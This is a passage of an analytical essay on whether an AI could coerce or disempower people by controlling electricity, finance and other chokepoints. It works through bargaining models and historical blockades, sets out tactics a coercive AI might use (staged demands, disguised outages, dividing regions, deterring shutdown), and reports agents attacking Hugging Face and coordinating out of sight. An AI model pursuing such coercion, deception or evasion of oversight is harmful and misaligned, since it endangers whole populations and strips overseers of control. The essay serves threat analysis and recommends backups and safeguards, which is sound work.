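If H is 1,000 instead of the 100 in earlier examples, a target will make a concession that means a loss of 60 even when q is as low as 0.07. Such an AI could probably get small concessions from almost anyone. Permanent submission is a much larger loss. If that loss is 900, q has to exceed 0.9. Demanding permanent submission also lowers q, because people who have given up every means of resistance cannot make the AI keep its side of the bargain.

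A coercer can still extract permanent submission. Many conquered peoples have preferred subjection to death, and a family without water may give little thought to humanity's future. If such a family puts C at 100, it will submit for a slightly better than one-in-ten chance that the harm will stop. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the target's estimate of C, which nobody can infer from the size of the demand.

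The inequality also assumes that a target that holds out suffers the full harm. A target may instead have some chance, r, of restoring the supply by its own efforts in time to avoid the harm. Holding out then costs (1 − r)H on average, while conceding still costs C + (1 − q)H. The target does better by conceding only if:

(q − r)H > C

Suppose H is 1,000, C is 400 and q is 0.5. If the target has no hope of restoring the supply itself, the left-hand side is 500, so the target concedes. If it thinks it has a one-in-five chance, the left-hand side falls to 300 and it refuses. If r is as high as q, no amount of harm is enough, because people who think they are as likely to get the electricity back by repairing the grid as by surrendering have no reason to surrender. An AI that wanted obedience would therefore have to convince people both that repair was hopeless and that it would keep its promises.

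The table applies this to the seven obstacles. The effects are inferences, and each depends on the assumption beside it.

| Obstacle | Inferred effect of greater capability | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete control | Weakens, so r falls | People cannot run vital systems by hand |
| Substitution | Weakens, so H rises | The AI also controls the main substitutes |
| Evasion | Weakens where trade leaves records, so H rises | The AI can physically stop the rest |
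| Harm to the coercer | Weakens, so the cut-off can last longer and H rises | The AI can maintain its own power and hardware |
| Disunity among coercers | Weakens, so r falls | No capable rival helps the targets |
| Weak assurance | Probably gets worse, so q falls | People cannot verify or punish broken promises |
| Resistance to outside pressure | Unclear, since C could fall or rise | For C to fall, people must still listen to the AI |

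The assumptions in the first five rows are not independent, because an AI with enough robots could satisfy several of them at once, while an AI without any might satisfy none.

### Getting round a high cost of conceding

An AI that wanted permanent submission could demand it in stages. Suppose it makes twenty demands, and meeting each one means a loss of 30. Refusing a demand carries a 50% chance of a loss of 100, and complying removes that risk. Each demand alone is worth accepting, because the expected loss from refusing is 50, but accepting all twenty means losing 600. A target that foresees the whole series should refuse the first demand. A series of demands also gives people time to build alternatives, as buyers of Chinese rare earths are doing.

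This reply is much weaker if each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. The AI might first demand to manage a city's emergency generators. That may look like a minor administrative change, but the city would be less likely to cope with a later cut-off. Officials would find it hard to know when they had conceded too much.

Rewards could make conceding easier, but a promised reward is as doubtful as a promise to stop the harm unless the AI delivers the reward first. Only about 5 per cent of West Berliners accepted the Soviet offer of food during the blockade, but they knew it came from an adversary. Rewards would probably work better from a service that people already liked. Germany gained its influence over south-eastern Europe in the 1930s by willingly buying the region's goods.

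If the AI disguises a cut-off as a breakdown, it can weaken people but cannot compel them, because they do not learn what it wants. It could instead hide only its identity, by posing as a government or as an adviser whose recommendations would end the crisis.

People might take a long time to find out that an AI had deceived them. In November 2026, a run of outages in the United States grounded flights for hours and interrupted some Microsoft services for days. Many people suspected something worse than the cause given in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), which cites a report that bankers and security officials blamed updates rushed out to protect systems from AI hackers. Even so, an AI that relied on deception would remain at risk, because a single exposure would lower q in every later dispute.

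Dividing the targets may be the most effective method of the four. Oil companies undid the embargo on the Netherlands by sending tankers from elsewhere, but a bank with working systems cannot easily serve the customers of a bank whose systems have failed. If ten regions lose power and the AI promises to reconnect the first five that comply, each has a reason to hurry, even if all ten would do better to refuse together. The same method works within a government. Lesotho's prime minister held out in 1986, but a general with less to lose overthrew him and expelled the refugees. An AI that could read everyone's messages would be well placed to find such a person.

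Targets can respond by sharing supplies. Regions with electricity can send food and fuel to those without it, and European countries shared gas with one another in 2022. But such cooperation often takes time to arrange. After the 1973 embargo began, oil-importing countries took about nine months to agree in principle to pool their supplies, and a city without electricity could not wait that long.

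### What present systems can do

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that a model from the American company Anthropic was the first to complete a 32-step attack that would take people an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had also completed a test involving industrial systems, again in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two models from OpenAI, another American company, broke into a much better protected network in every completed run. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) describes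 a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models moved physical equipment in an isolated industrial laboratory.

Recent evidence also suggests that AI can persuade people and coordinate with other AIs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a 2025 AISI study found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the commentary *Part 2: The Intruder That Answers To No One*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that 1,206 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Some recruited others to end their own runs to gather information for the group. About two-fifths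 of the agents did not join the attack, so coordination was extensive but far from complete.

None of this demonstrates lasting control of infrastructure. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards in the December test, and no security team was trying to stop them. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI nevertheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

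A more basic limitation is that breaking into a system doesn't ensure lasting control of it. Owners can disconnect a machine, replace it or restore it from a backup, and AISI's simulations had no owners trying to do so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside parts of its systems for about three days, and the commentary mentions no demands. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reported a warning that some public websites and services might temporarily go offline. Shifting someone's political opinions is also very different from getting a government to surrender. To show lasting control, an AI would have to keep a vital service from its owners for weeks while they tried to recover it, and none of these tests measured that.

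## Whether an AI would need people to comply

Most sanctions fail because the target government refuses to change its policy. But an AI that controlled the electricity supply might not need any government to change its policy, as long as nobody could switch the AI off. The low success rates in the sanctions datasets would then be a poor guide to its prospects. The effect of cut-offs on a target's ability to act would matter more.

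How much this objection matters depends on what the AI still needs from people. It might need their work and at least their grudging consent, for example to repair power lines and make chips. It might be able to do the work itself and need people only not to interfere. Or it might need nothing from them, because nothing they could do would affect it.

| What the AI needs from people | Relevant outcome | Closest historical cases |
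|---|---|---|
| Labour and consent | Lasting compliance | Germany's merchant ships in 1919, Lesotho in 1986 |
| Only non-interference | Denial, or successful deterrence | Oil shortages in Germany in 1918 and Japan in 1945, German caution before the gas cut-off |
| Nothing | Survival, displacement or death, whatever people decide | Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, in part |

Even when coercion succeeded, the task demanded was far simpler than running an AI's supply chain. Germany handed over its ships once, and Lesotho flew out about 60 refugees. A chip factory needs skilled people to do careful work every day, and people who hate their employer can do it badly in ways that are hard to detect.

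Non-interference is much easier to ask for, because "leave the data centre alone" is a deterrent demand, which only requires people to refrain from acting. The sanctions datasets also miss most successful deterrence. If deterrence failed, though, an AI would have to be unusually thorough in denying people the means to interfere. In October 1918 the German air force was close to running out of fuel, but millions of Germans could still have cut a cable. The Allies only had to stop an army, whereas an AI with vulnerable hardware would also have to stop small groups, or repair the damage faster than they caused it.

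Every government has needed people, at least as soldiers. Azerbaijan came closest to being an exception in Nagorno-Karabakh, because it wanted the land and did not need the inhabitants.

### Why a deal might be better than a fight

An AI whose goals conflicted with ours might still prefer an agreement, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. The philosopher Simon Goldstein explores this possibility in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* using the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why most conflicts between states end without violence.

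Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a fraction d. The AI can then expect p(1 − d) from a war, and humanity (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides do better with a peaceful division if the AI's share lies between:

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The distance between these limits is always d, the share of resources that war would destroy, so a more destructive war widens the range of possible deals. If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each expects 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both sides than war.

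The two sides may still fail to agree if they have different information. Suppose the AI estimates its chance of winning at 70 per cent and humanity estimates its own at 60 per cent. The AI will accept no less than 0.56 and humanity no less than 0.48, which together exceed the total to be divided. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially likely between people and AI, because tests measure an AI's abilities poorly, neither side has fought such a war before, and both have reason to bluff. Many people may also assume that an AI will always be docile, and so see no reason to bargain with it.

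A deal can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose humanity and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war now would decide who gets both years' resources but destroy a fifth of them. Humanity has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, so it expects 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 from fighting. By next year its chance will have fallen to 10 per cent, and the AI will have to offer it only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Even if the AI gives up everything this year, humanity gets only 1.08, so it does better to attack now. Both sides would gain if the AI could commit to giving humanity a larger share next year, but nothing would make it keep the promise. This is the problem of assurance again, now caused by a change in power. An agreement about an off-switch is particularly difficult because the switch determines who will be stronger later.

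Goldstein adds that wars between states often stay limited because both sides have similar things they want spared, such as cities and civilians. An AI may have neither, so people might have little to offer it in exchange for sparing theirs.

He restricts his argument to AI with roughly human-level power. He compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an ant-hill, who loses too little from the conflict for it to matter. The formula gives a similar result. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 1 per cent of the resources, a deal is still possible, but it leaves humanity with only about 1 to 2 per cent of them.

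### When mutual need protects people

People might hope to do better than this because the AI would need them. Mohseni (2026) tests this hope with a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni asks when people would be better off than they were before AI existed, a higher standard than being better off than they would be after a war.

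In the model, people get a share x of all resources and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was 0.63. If AI raises s to 3, a third of the resources gives them the same welfare. Mohseni calls this necessary share x_h.

The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could produce without human help. If it does not care about people at all, an arrangement can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if:

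θ < 1 − x_h

The reason is that the AI will pay no more for human help than the help is worth to it. Suppose it can produce 100 with human help and all the resources. If it could produce 40 alone, it gains from any arrangement that costs it less than 60 per cent of the resources, which leaves plenty of room for the third that people need. If it could produce 80 alone, it will give up at most 20 per cent, and people end up worse off than before. (If keeping workers and their infrastructure going takes more than x_h, that larger share replaces x_h in the condition.)

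The theorem's condition concerns how much of its supply chain an AI can run, not how clever it is. A brilliant AI that cannot repair its own power lines still needs people to repair them.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when negotiations fail. Mohseni writes γ for the damage as a fraction of the AI's possible output, and the condition becomes θ < 1 − x_h + γ. In the example with an independence of 0.8, people who could destroy output worth 20 could keep up to 40 per cent of the resources, which is enough. But if the AI became ten times as productive and people could still destroy only 20, γ would fall to 0.02 and the limit to 22 per cent.

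People may not get a good arrangement even when one is possible. Suppose the AI depends on them completely, but a breakdown in negotiations would cost them half their former welfare. An AI strong enough to dictate terms could push them down to that level, which would take only about 13 per cent of the resources. Control of a chokepoint would give the AI this power, because people who would lose their electricity if talks failed would work for very little. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A mutually beneficial arrangement was possible in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

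Once the AI is fully independent and people can no longer damage it, only its concern for them keeps them as well off as before. Let α be the weight it gives to human welfare, with 1 − α on its own output, and κ its output per unit of resources. People can keep their former welfare only if α is at least:

κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

When x_h is a third, this minimum is 0.35 if κ is 1 and 0.98 if κ is 100. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on how one measures the two sides' benefits. The upward trend depends on assuming that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that a more capable AI always gets more out of each extra unit. If its goals were easy to satisfy, it would not need to be nearly so well disposed.

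Competition between AI systems could erode this goodwill. If systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, those that leave a third to people will lose ground to selfish ones that leave nothing, unless penalties take at least a third from the selfish ones. Suppose monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take half the resources of each one caught. The average penalty is 25 per cent, less than a third, so the selfish systems spread. Catching 90 per cent raises the average penalty to 45 per cent, and they die out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, the selfish ones take over once they make up about a quarter of it.

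According to one of the theorems, people who control a chokepoint have leverage only if the AI cannot get what they supply elsewhere. If several similar groups can supply it, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if negotiations failed. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the AI's essential supplies, and this group stays better off than before AI until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 to be better off when independence is only 0.5, although that gap comes from assuming that they bargain from a weaker position.

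The theorems follow from the model, but Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, and that people's power to damage it will not keep up. Much also depends on what happens when talks fail. An AI that could get what it wanted without touching anything people had might leave them alone, and Mohseni agrees that they would be no worse off. But he argues that an AI with insatiable goals would want the same land, energy and materials as people, and could outbid them without fighting.

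### Control that people hand over

An AI might not have to coerce anyone to gain control of essential services. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that people will willingly give AI control of the power grid, the financial system and the internet. The institute wants humanity to stop developing AI before it becomes too powerful to control, though the essay gives only its author's views.

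According to the essay, companies connect the best available AI to whatever makes money, so by the time a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, it will probably already be running many important services. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good AI. One studies the AI's recommendations before trading, while the other follows them blindly and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the careless firm makes much more money. The same competitive pressure would weaken human oversight elsewhere.

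Switching the AI off would then be physically possible but politically very difficult. A hospital that saves 200 patients a week with AI, up from 100, would let 100 more people die each week if it removed the AI. In 1931 the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes to honour Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics said this would kill people and cost tens of millions of dollars, and President Hoover settled for one minute of voluntarily dimmed lights. A blackout in Texas in 2021 killed some 700 people. The Edison example is weak evidence about an emergency, because leaving the lights on endangered nobody. But people would also disagree about how dangerous an AI was, while the harm from switching it off would be obvious.

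*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for American national security, describes how this dependence could deepen. AI systems write emails at first, then manage projects, then run whole supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. Meanwhile, people lose the skills to do the work themselves. Armies cannot give the systems up, because an army without them would lose to one that had them. Each decision to hand over more work saves time or money, so people surrender control without ever deciding to.

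Germany came to depend on Russian gas in a somewhat similar way, by buying it, and the fear of losing the gas influenced its policy more than losing it did. That fear turned out to be exaggerated, but Germany still had engineers who knew how to use other fuels and neighbours that could sell it gas. A society that had forgotten how to run its grid would have more reason to be afraid.

A voluntary handover avoids most of the resistance in the historical record. The AI makes no demand, so a government loses no face by handing over the service, and nobody has reason to organise an airlift. But people who let an AI run a service have not agreed to obey it. The conflict would begin when they tried to take the service back, and the AI would then have to deter them or physically stop them. Both would be easier than in most of the historical cases, because dependence makes a cut-off more harmful and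 lost skills make the supply harder to restore. The German example also suggests that an AI would do better to rely on people's fear of a cut-off than to carry one out.

### Repairs, rivals and backups

Advanced AI would probably depend on people for years before it could do without them. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in the nineteenth century that machines might treat us kindly because their existence would depend on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines this idea with a model in which AI systems sometimes fail and people decide which ones to restore. If people prioritize systems that benefit them, those systems become more common. The effect requires people to use AI's dependence on them to choose between systems, and it weakens as AI systems learn to restore themselves or become too numerous for people to look after. A fully self-sufficient population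 of AI systems could keep growing while the human population shrank.

This makes the period of dependence valuable, but nobody knows how long it will last. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still comes from people. He also wants people to secure binding commitments while they can still halt development, since an AI that agreed to them later would have much more say over the terms. But a rule to halt any AI that becomes too capable gives every capable AI a reason to hide what it can do.

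Rival AI systems could also protect people, much as neutral countries fed Germany for the first years of the blockade. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) accepts that a superintelligence would probably be indifferent to human interests, but argues that catastrophe would still not be certain. It first models an AI that people can still punish, then one too strong to punish that must compete with rivals for what people produce, and then one with no rivals. The bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future.

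In Mohseni's model, though, rival AI systems can bid up the price of human help only to what it is worth. If AI systems are 80 per cent independent, people get at most 20 per cent of the resources, however many bidders there are. Rivals may be more useful for preventing any one system from controlling everything. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they find it harder to combine against people. He borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate.

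Governments can also seriously damage AI systems, at least for now. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could sabotage one another's AI projects relatively easily, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. In Mohseni's terms, γ is still well above zero. Sabotage would be less useful against an AI that a country's own hospitals and grid depended on, because an attack would also harm patients.

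People could reduce that problem by keeping other ways to run essential services. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an organisation can have the legal right to shut down an AI and physical access to the machines, but still be unable to act because it has no alternative. They recommend independent backup systems, staff who can still do the work, and rehearsals of the changeover. A backup that relies on the same AI, data or power supply may fail at the same time. Manual breakers, and crews like those in Ukraine in 2015, have to be in place before a crisis.

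Such preparations increase r, the chance that people can restore a supply by their own efforts. This would make people less willing to give in to an AI's threats and harder for an AI to disable through denial. But a company that trains people to do work an AI does more cheaply has higher costs than its competitors, and the same competitive pressure leads companies to hand over control in the first place. Regulation could impose the cost on all companies equally. The paper by Sienicki and Sienicki is a conceptual analysis and does not estimate how much backup capacity would be enough.

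### Disempowerment and extinction

An AI could permanently take control from people without killing them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this outcome, permanent disempowerment, from extinction and from the permanent loss of civilisation's ability to recover. Disempowered people might be numerous and even prosperous. People who depend heavily on AI are not disempowered as long as they could still change the arrangement.

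An AI that needs human labour has a reason to keep its workers alive, though not to let them decide anything. An AI that only needs people not to interfere may even have a reason to keep them comfortable, since hungry people with nothing to lose are more likely to attack its power lines. In both cases the AI is more likely to disempower people than to deliberately exterminate them, but a prolonged cut-off could still kill enormous numbers of people in cities.

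An AI that needs nothing from people has no reason to protect them for their usefulness, but that does not give it a reason to kill them. Some writers expect it to have less reason to harm people than an AI that still depended on them. Extinction also requires more than a collapse of essential services. People live all over the world, and some depend very little on electricity or banks. Even the deadliest blockades, such as those of Germany and Biafra, left most of the population alive. Anyone who argues that an AI's control of chokepoints would lead to extinction must therefore explain what would kill the survivors.

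The AI might gradually take the land and energy that people live on. Mohseni compares this to the decline of American horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them, without anyone having to want them dead. Horses did not die out, however, probably because many people still liked having them.
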